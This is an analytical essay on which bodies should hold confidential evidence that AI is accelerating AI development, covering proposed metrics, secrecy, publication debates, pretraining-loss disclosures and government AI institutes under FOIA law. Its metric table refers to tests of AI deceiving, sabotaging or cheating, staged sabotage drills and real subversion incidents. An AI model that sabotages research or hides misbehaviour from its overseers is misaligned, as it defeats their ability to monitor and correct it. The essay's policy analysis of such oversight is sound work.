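# Who Should Hold Confidential Evidence That AI Is Speeding Up Its Own Development

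## What the evidence is and why companies guard it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, already use AI this way. Outsiders know far less about how much this speeds up the work, because the data that could help them find out is mostly on the developers' own servers. This data includes staff surveys, computing budgets, and logs of what AI agents did and who checked them. Anything that shows whether, and how much, AI is speeding up the development of better AI is called acceleration evidence. Some of it would help competitors or hostile governments, and some would merely embarrass the company. Even people who agree that outsiders need to see this evidence disagree about which outsiders should see it and on what terms.

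### Why outsiders want to know the pace

The concern starts from a feedback loop. Researchers use a model to write code and run experiments, the experiments lead to a better model, and the better model does more of the research behind the next one. *When AI builds itself* describes an early stage of this loop at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and working faster as a result. In the loop's most advanced form, an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

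Nobody knows whether progress will keep accelerating as AI helps to build better AI, or whether the effect will fade. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Some participants expected each gain to bring the next one sooner. Others expected bottlenecks like those described by Amdahl's law in computer science: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once the other parts set the pace. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed. That limit would no longer apply if AI later learned to do the other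 half of the work too.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that a runaway is possible. The report adds that it could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside it. Faster progress would leave everyone else less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. People also understand research less well when AI systems do most of it. More data might not end the argument, since each camp can explain away the other's evidence. For example, observers can disagree about whether the same thing is a bottleneck or a source of future growth. The participants still wanted better data, but they disagreed about how much of it should go privately to governments and how much to the public.

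For now, outsiders have to rely on proxies, as the research group Epoch AI has pointed out. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Others at METR disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as a line before 2025.

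### Fourteen things a company could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out 14 metrics that would be better than proxies and rate how sensitive each one is. The table lists them from least to most sensitive. "Compute" means processing power, the main material input to AI research besides people.

| Metric | What it measures | Sensitivity | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
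| AI research tests | How well AI does tasks such as replicating a paper or picking ideas to test | Low | Companies with strong results publish them anyway; weak results may go missing |
| Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how they use AI and how much time it saves | Low | Subjective, so of little use to a competitor |
| Human–AI comparisons | Performance of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate | Could undercut marketing of AI agents, or stir fears about jobs and runaway progress |
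| Oversight drills | Share of staged sabotage attempts by an AI that the company's controls catch | Low to moderate | Totals give little away; breakdowns reveal ways to attack |
| Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability of AI to deceive, sabotage or cheat on its tasks | Low to moderate | Several companies already publish results; bad ones would reflect on their products |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance | Low to moderate | Leaders may advertise it; laggards may hide their standing |
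| Researcher time | How researchers divide their hours, as logged by software | Low to moderate | Reveals workflows and, in detail, strategic priorities |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate | Shows the structure of spending but no techniques |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-produced code and analysis with defects, by level of human review | Moderate to high | Could expose poor oversight |
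| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high | Damages confidence in products and reveals specific vulnerabilities |
| Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Salaries invite criticism; internal targets reveal strategy |
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and what human approval each needs | Moderate to high | Could reveal security practices and weak points |
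| AI in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | High | Reveals internal decision-making and strategy |
| Compute distribution | How compute divides among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | High | Reveals resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |

Several of these ratings depend on the result. A trial is harmless to publish if people still beat AI at research, but not if AI working alone beats everybody. So some metrics that look safe to publish now would become sensitive just as research became automated.

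Two of the metrics are surveys of the same staff, but they differ greatly in commercial sensitivity. The first asks researchers what percentage speed-up they get from AI tools, or how many hours a week the tools save them. A competitor could do little with the answers. The second asks whether AI generated the options for a particular decision, such as whether to scale up a training run, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted more or less unchanged. Those answers describe how the company chooses what to build.

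The harmless survey is also a weak one. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such things. The sensitive survey also relies on judgement, and researchers may prefer to understate how much an AI system decided for them.

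Measuring compute distribution doesn't require anyone's opinion. If AI agents are doing more of the research, the company will use more compute to run models internally relative to what it uses to serve customers. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth, though a surge in customer demand would also move the ratio. Capital share is a cruder measure. A company that spends 60 on compute and 40 on everything else has a capital share of 60%; if it replaces half of that 40 with compute at the same cost, the share rises to 80%. The share would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company decided on a larger training run. A company can write down its permission lists without measuring anything, but they record the rules rather than the practice, so they don't show whether a required human approval takes only two seconds.

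Chan and colleagues pick out four metrics for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share. Sensitivity alone does not explain the choice, because capital share is rated only moderately sensitive and three metrics with higher ratings are not on the list.

### Four reasons for secrecy

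The reason companies give most openly for guarding this evidence is that it could help rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Chan and colleagues note that many developers had already stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024. The motive is commercial, but there is also a public interest in secrecy. If a leak lets slower companies catch up, the whole field moves faster, which people worried about the feedback loop want to avoid.

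Foreign governments may also want this evidence. Toner and colleagues expect that, if AI research becomes highly automated, access to compute will largely determine how much an organisation can speed up its research, which would make compute advantages between countries more important. They suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on automation inside foreign companies. Other governments are presumably considering the same for American companies.

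Even a figure published with good intentions can be sensitive. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data" and hoped it would help companies agree on limits. The article also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken no more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Within a day a forum commenter, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train such models. Another commenter replied that the strongest models may well have used more. Either way, every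 government now has a rough idea of how much computing it takes to train a model of that class.

Companies also guard this evidence because it can affect share prices and public opinion. Toner and colleagues observe that a company may release information selectively to support a story that attracts investment, while Chan and colleagues observe that it may understate automation for fear of government intervention. A developer could therefore want a high number for its investors and a low one for its regulator. These concerns seem the weakest reason to withhold anything from the public, who may be right to be alarmed. They still matter for how a holder of the evidence behaves, because anyone who sees a figure early could trade on it if it is likely to move the share price.

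Companies have a stronger case for guarding evidence of security weaknesses. If a permission list shows that AI agents can change a company's production code without review, an intruder who sees it would learn what to take over first. Records of subversion incidents, or of which sabotage attempts got past the controls, pose the same risk. Research methods may keep their value, but this evidence is much less useful to an intruder once the company has fixed the weakness, so delaying its publication may be enough protection.

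### How much one number gives away

Compute use can raise several of these worries at once. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of what a developer might disclose: 64% of compute on research to make models more capable, 19% on serving customers, 4% on other research, 4% on safeguard classifiers (software that screens for misuse) and 7% idle. A rival learns how hard the company is pushing capability research and how much revenue it is giving up to do so. A foreign government with an estimate of the company's total compute can calculate the absolute amount used for research. A newspaper will divide 64 by 4 and report that capability research gets sixteen times as much compute as all other research. Security becomes a concern only with finer detail, such as a breakdown by data centre, which would show where the most valuable work is done.

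The trouble is that outsiders can hardly interpret anything else without this number. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in research compute. The argument uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

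where labour includes work by both people and AI. Doubling compute while labour stays the same makes research 37% faster. Doubling labour while compute stays the same makes it 46% faster. An outsider who sees a speed-up of around 40% therefore cannot tell whether AI is doing the work of many new researchers or the company has simply bought more chips. The exponents are debatable, but Tadepalli maintains that the conclusion does not hang on them.

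Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they split their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland points out that this would also help companies prove what percentage of their compute goes to AI research when they say they are holding back. Anthropic has already voluntarily published a snapshot of how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Wheatley (2026) reported on in September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Chan and colleagues had rated this kind of data highly sensitive six months earlier. The rating may have been too cautious, but it is more likely that a snapshot from a willing company reveals less than the regular, detailed figures a monitor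 would want.

### Five questions for a holder

A holder is any body outside the developer that receives acceleration evidence and must protect it. Government offices, auditors and spy agencies would be very different holders, but the same five questions apply to each.

A holder needs staff who can interpret the evidence, and developers would probably want to hire the same people. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. For example, a rising capital share might reflect automation or expensive chips.

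Whoever holds the evidence may struggle to check it, because companies would collect most of the 14 metrics themselves, each using its own definitions. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties corroborate the results, or that outside organisations run the staff surveys to a standard protocol. Some figures are easier to check than others. An auditor can trace capital share back to the accounts, while a survey about high-stakes decisions depends on what staff choose to write.

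Any body that holds the evidence must be able to keep it secret. A body that gathers evidence from every developer is a more attractive target than any one of them. Secrecy also conflicts with the need for expertise, because each specialist who can read the data is one more person who can leak it or take it to a rival.

The most obvious threat to the holder's independence is the developer, which may pay the holder, control its access or edit what it publishes. Dependence on a government can be as bad if that government badly wants its own companies to win.

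Whoever holds the evidence needs either the power to act on it or permission to warn someone who has that power. They may also need to act before the evidence is clear. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened. If one remaining human task is holding everything up, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics barely move. A holder that waits for an unmistakable figure may therefore get it too late for it to be useful.

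## The case for publishing most of it

Publication settles most of these questions at once. When a figure is published, nobody has to keep it secret or ask permission to warn people about it, and anyone with the expertise can try to interpret it. Supporters of publication would make openness the default and leave only a small remainder of the evidence to a confidential holder.

### What the Institute for Progress would make public

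IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, made the fullest version of this case in August 2026. The month before, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP examined the claims behind their letter and found that the public evidence of a speed-up pointed both ways. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its models had moved onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no change. IFP wants companies to publish five kinds of information:

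- the general science of AI, such as scaling laws (how performance rises with resources) and how much of recent progress came from better data, better algorithms or each stage of training
- how well AI does the tasks that make up AI research, from debugging code to setting a team's priorities
- what each company is doing, including its research headcount, the tasks it delegates to AI, how often people review the results, the gap between its internal and public models, and how it divides its compute
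- how each company manages the risks of automation, and what has gone wrong
- the documents that set out how its models should behave, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish

IFP argues that keeping the general science secret protects very little. Most or all of the leading companies in the United States and China probably understand it already, so publishing it is unlikely to change who is ahead. Companies also used to publish this kind of research. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

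If IFP is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from people who don't build large models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author had to estimate the contribution of data by training small models on combinations of each year's public methods and public data. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that a leading model might take. A large developer presumably has much better figures from its own training runs.

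IFP can't say that rivals already know what goes on inside a particular company, so it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. That is a value judgement, and it covers some of the data that Chan and colleagues rated most sensitive, such as compute distribution. People who accept the argument about general science could reasonably reject this one.

IFP makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies lack, and accepts that some information may be suitable to share only with the US government. It's hard to tell how large this exception is because, under a voluntary system, each company decides what counts as a breakthrough and has only a rough idea of what Chinese companies know. The exception would also grow if the feedback loop took hold, since a company whose AI systems were making discoveries every week would have more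 breakthroughs to protect.

The system would be voluntary because IFP does not recommend legal mandates for these metrics. IFP does want Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and model behaviour, which pending bills would partly do. For the other metrics, it wants employees to press their leaders, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, to restore the norm of publishing. One of IFP's tests for any policy is whether it would create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

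### Reporting on a fixed date

Companies already publish some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but they choose when to release it. In a workshop report for CSET, the Georgetown centre, Toner and colleagues described this evidence as "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." They added that the first transparency laws for advanced AI do not focus on signs of research automation. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so the public may learn of an improvement months after it has begun to speed up that research.

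Companies usually announce test scores when they release a model. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed in a podcast interview that they publish their highest internal score on a regular schedule, perhaps every three months, whether or not the model is for sale. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarises her proposal. If a company releases one model in January and the next in October, the public currently sees two scores nine months apart. Under Cotra's schedule, it would also see scores in April and July, so it could learn of a sudden jump in April without waiting until October.

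The schedule would reveal little about methods. Its weakness is that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are tidier than real work and soon become too easy. So Cotra also wants companies to report the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, which would show how far people had stopped writing and reviewing code themselves.

Cotra is sceptical of having a government agency collect such figures in confidence. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and Cotra thinks they need to argue about them in the open. A small agency short of technical staff would struggle to interpret the evidence in time, or to convince others if it raised an alarm. Cotra compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments would have found it much harder to impose the necessary measures if no one else had seen the epidemiological data. The comparison is persuasive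 on whether people would believe a warning, but less so on the harm publication could do, because publishing research data may help a competitor, whereas publishing case counts doesn't help a virus.

### OpenAI opens its record

The best test of the argument so far came on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI published figures that a company would normally keep confidential. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use such figures to agree on common limits that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

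OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the calculation starts from the probability *p* that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(*p*).

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it gave the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI is now aiming for about 50%, a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, where it expects further transformative abilities.

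Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

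Because OpenAI published the separate data points and not just the headline "seven times faster", outsiders could see that progress was uneven during the slow years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, more than three years' worth at the average pace METR found for the period. The loss then almost stopped falling. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models had come from later stages of training.

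The dates also let outsiders challenge METR's analysis. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) noticed that the bend coincided with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. The line may have steepened because a technical problem went away and a backlog of ordinary human research arrived all at once. If so, it is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that METR should have mentioned it.

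Others ran new experiments. Eight days after the release, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reported a test of 19 models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, newer ones still scored higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability, by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. In response to a complaint that measuring loss on code favours recent models, which train on more of it, Ivanov tested other kinds of text and got much the same result.

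A confidential holder could in principle have done all this work, but it would have needed someone who remembered Brockman's remark, someone with 19 models and the computers to run them, and a good reason to question its own first analysis.

### Anthropic's reply and its gaps

On December 4 Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses.

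| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but the second-worst score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, and gave a rough ceiling on training compute for most of the year's Claude models. That was generous by industry standards, but the ceiling doesn't cover every model, so readers still can't tell how much compute the largest ones took. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Neither the curves nor the ceiling show whether people or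 AI systems found the better algorithms, the question that matters most to anyone worried about the feedback loop.

Even the size of the algorithmic gains depends on a calculation that outsiders can't repeat. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, had explained why a week earlier. Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, uses a common model in which the outcome turns on

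*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

Without more computing hardware, automated research keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Davidson uses invented numbers to show why *r* is hard to measure. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to do as well, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But some algorithms help more at larger scale. With only the 10^25 operations used for the 2025 model, the new algorithms might match the old ones at 2.5 × 10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. If research inputs grew 2.7-fold over the same year, the first calculation gives an *r* of 1.2 and the second gives 0.92. Davidson guesses that the real correction for scale is small and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

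### The price of openness

Pachocki conceded that the loss record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Supporters of publication can add that a company can reveal its position without revealing its methods, since competitors can't infer the data or design behind a loss of 0.76. They may still learn where to look, though. Raschka took the record as confirmation that pretraining was still improving, after a period when reinforcement learning had received most of the attention. A company that had cut its pretraining budget might now restore it. The argument therefore supports publishing trends and totals, but is weak support for publishing explanations. Anthropic seems to make the same distinction. A month before publishing its loss curve, it had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

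Critics also expect companies to choose flattering figures. OpenAI did pick a measure on which its newest models look spectacular. However, Techkoll reported that METR found no matching bend in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own. By December 5, three METR researchers had suggested that this was because models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which affects their index scores but not the loss. Public debate put OpenAI's series in context within two weeks because outsiders had other measures of the same models. They have nothing comparable for the share of code that AI reviews inside OpenAI, and Cotra's fixed dates would not stop a company from choosing an easy benchmark. Naming the metrics in advance, as IFP does, would help more, though it would not ensure that the figures are true.

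The problem gets worse if companies adopt limits based on a published figure, because they would then want the figure to look bad. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could have any level of capability.

The hardest problem is that companies can stop a voluntary series. They published their methods voluntarily in 2020 and 2022 and later stopped. Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its research AI performs and how well its staff oversee AI agents, but publishing once does not oblige it to do so again. Supporters of publication reply that if companies published on a fixed schedule, everyone would notice a missed date, which would be a warning. They add that companies respond to one another. Anthropic released its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI released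 its own, and four days after Mowshowitz publicly called on Anthropic to do so.

Neither reply is very reassuring in the case that worries Cotra most, in which one company gets far ahead, sells products only slightly better than its competitors' and keeps its best models to itself. Such a company would have little need for its rivals' goodwill. A missed report would make people suspicious, but the reason could as easily be a lawsuit as a breakthrough, and people still wouldn't know how fast the company was moving. IFP's legal duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers would still apply, though research can speed up without causing a reportable incident. A legal duty to publish the metrics would address this better than either reply, but it would require the regulatory machinery that IFP would rather avoid.

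## The case for government AI institutes

Even the strongest supporters of publication would let companies withhold some evidence, and companies can stop publishing the rest whenever they like. Companies could still share unpublished evidence with an outside body. An obvious candidate is a government AI institute, which tests advanced AI and advises government, usually without power to compel companies. Two such institutes already handle some of the industry's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. The American institute, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026.

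### What an institute has to offer

An institute employs people who test AI models full time, so it should be better than an ordinary ministry at interpreting a developer's data. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the aim was to build scientific capability inside government to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact." Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued in *CAISI Letter* that the United States would increasingly need public as well as private capacity to monitor AI development, and that more research by CAISI's experts would also help American companies.

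Developers are also used to trusting these institutes with valuable models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A company willing to lend the government a model that readily helps with hacking may also be willing to share a spreadsheet of its computing budget.

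Supporters see the lack of legal power as an advantage. A company that tells a regulator that its AI agents approve most of their own code may be giving the regulator evidence for a case against it. An institute that can't fine anyone can ask for the same information without raising that worry. CIO Dive reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed CAISI's emphasis on voluntary testing when the centre took that name in 2025. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

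Unlike a nonprofit evaluator, an institute also answers to elected politicians. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a shift of resources away from dangerous research. If so, those leaders need to receive the evidence in a form they trust, and a government's own scientists may be best placed to deliver it.

### Money, desks and a direct line

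CAISSI is the kind of small agency that Ajeya Cotra doubted could interpret the evidence in time. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. IFP wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, which would bring CAISSI roughly level with UK AISI. That is about $457,000 per employee, though the money would also have to cover computing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million.

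IFP considers the centre's autonomy more important than its size. It wants CAISSI to station its own staff inside the leading companies, where they could follow major research projects, see how the companies use models before release, and judge how seriously managers take risk. This is the most important part of the plan for evidence of acceleration, because staff on site could ask what a figure means before they passed a misunderstanding on to Washington.

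IFP also wants CAISSI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. An institute is not much use for early warning if it joins the discussion after the first decisions, and an episode from the spring of 2026 suggests this can happen. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites a Politico report naming seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. The head of CAISI, Chris Fall, was not among them, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

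Some of IFP's other suggestions would give companies more to fear from the institute. CAISSI would advise on export controls for AI products and could sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. It could therefore influence where a company may sell its models and how much public money the company receives. CAISSI is already in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls on AI. IFP counts this as a benefit because the two can share expertise, but a cautious company might see it as a reason to share less.

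In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls instead for a new federally funded research centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department, because no existing federal body combines the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. Outside organisations run centres of this type under contract, so they can usually pay more than the civil service does. Higher pay would help with recruitment, but the arrangement would also put another organisation between the secrets and the officials responsible for them.

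### Models go in, but little research data does

Both institutes rely on agreements with AI companies for their access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British partners. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that a company would face no penalty for breaking such a memorandum. The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

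UK AISI has similar arrangements. In a review of its work, AISI described memoranda between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, which all include commitments to work with the institute. It also described a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for "shared data access". The topics it lists are monitoring models' written reasoning, AI's emotional effects on users, and AI's impact on economic activity. The last topic concerns the whole economy and wouldn't require DeepMind to reveal how much of its own research AI does.

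The public descriptions of all these agreements cover models, testing and joint research, but not staff surveys, compute budgets or logs of what AI agents did. The American agreements support "information-sharing", so a willing company could hand over such data, but nothing announced suggests that CAISSI receives it routinely.

By testing models alone, an institute could measure about three of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed: a model's performance on AI research tasks, its tendency to deceive or sabotage, and how it compares with people doing the same work. It could measure none of the four metrics they recommended for confidential reporting to governments. Testing a model cannot show how a company divides its compute or how often its managers take an AI system's advice.

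Testing gives an institute a dated series of results that doesn't depend on the company's own figures. An institute that tests every new model can see a jump in ability before the public does. But its access is tied to release. Suppose a company starts using a model for its own research in January, gives it to an institute in May and releases it in June. The institute learns about the model a month before the public but four months after it began to speed up the company's work. If AI research were accelerating, those four months would matter most. Officials stationed inside the company could close the gap, as could an agreement to give the institute access when a model is first used internally.

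CAISI's results also reach people in other agencies. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in its tests, some of which may take place in classified settings, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. This makes sense for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, which requires biologists and people with security clearance. Far fewer people should see a company's research budget, and an agreement written for models may not make that distinction.

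The two institutes have recently diverged in what they publish. UK AISI has published a report on AI trends based on two years of evaluations. The trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that the results are aggregated, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the report as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. CAISI used to publish assessments too, but in 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause them while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

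### What the law protects

If a developer gave CAISSI its compute breakdown, the US Trade Secrets Act would help to keep it secret. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a business's trade secrets, or confidential information about its processes, operations and finances, unless another law authorises it. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. Because the Act's wording covers serving employees, it would be less useful against an official who left to join a rival. That person would face ordinary trade-secret law instead. CAISSI would also need contracts to bind any outside evaluators it brought in.

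Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the Act's fourth exemption lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person or company. For decades, most courts treated commercial or financial information as confidential only if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get information in future. The federal appeals court in Washington used a test that made it easier to withhold information that companies had volunteered.

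The Supreme Court abandoned the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamp payments. A grocers' trade group fought the release and won. The Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when two conditions hold:

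- its owner customarily and actually treats it as private
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy

It left open whether the second condition is always necessary. Three justices would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

A compute breakdown would easily pass this test if the agreement with CAISSI promised confidentiality. A staff survey that merely made the company look reckless would pass too, because the test doesn't depend on whether a competitor could use the information. In 2016 Congress told agencies to withhold records only where they could foresee harm from disclosure, and lower courts have differed on what that requirement adds for commercial information. Still, a company worried about FOIA requests has little reason to refuse to share its evidence with CAISSI.

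Two gaps in the exemption matter more for acceleration evidence than for most commercial secrets. First, a company that publishes some of its figures may find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps such figures private. A journalist requesting Anthropic's next snapshot of its compute allocation, for instance, could cite the one it already published. Second, the exemption covers information obtained from a person, so it protects the company's raw data more clearly than CAISI's own conclusions. An estimate that the company's research has doubled in speed may be more sensitive than the data behind it. The agency could try to withhold the estimate under another exemption, for internal deliberations. If the work took place under a formal cooperative research agreement, federal law would also allow the agency to withhold the results for up to five years. CAISI's announcement of its 2026 agreements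 doesn't say whether they are of this type.

British law reaches a similar result. Section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives an absolute exemption to information that a public body obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, but the public body must weigh this against the public interest in disclosure. The company's own data would usually fall under section 41. Protection for UK AISI's conclusions about the company would depend more on section 43, or on a separate exemption for national security, and a requester could argue before the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal that people deserve to know how fast AI is improving itself. Britain has no general equivalent of the American Trade Secrets Act, so a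 civil servant who leaked a purely commercial figure would more likely face dismissal or a civil claim than prison.

These laws mainly govern disclosure to outsiders. A FOIA exemption doesn't limit which officials may read a file, and it doesn't authorize an agency to withhold one from Congress. A developer that wants to know who in the government will see its data has to look at who runs the institute.

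### Who CAISSI answers to

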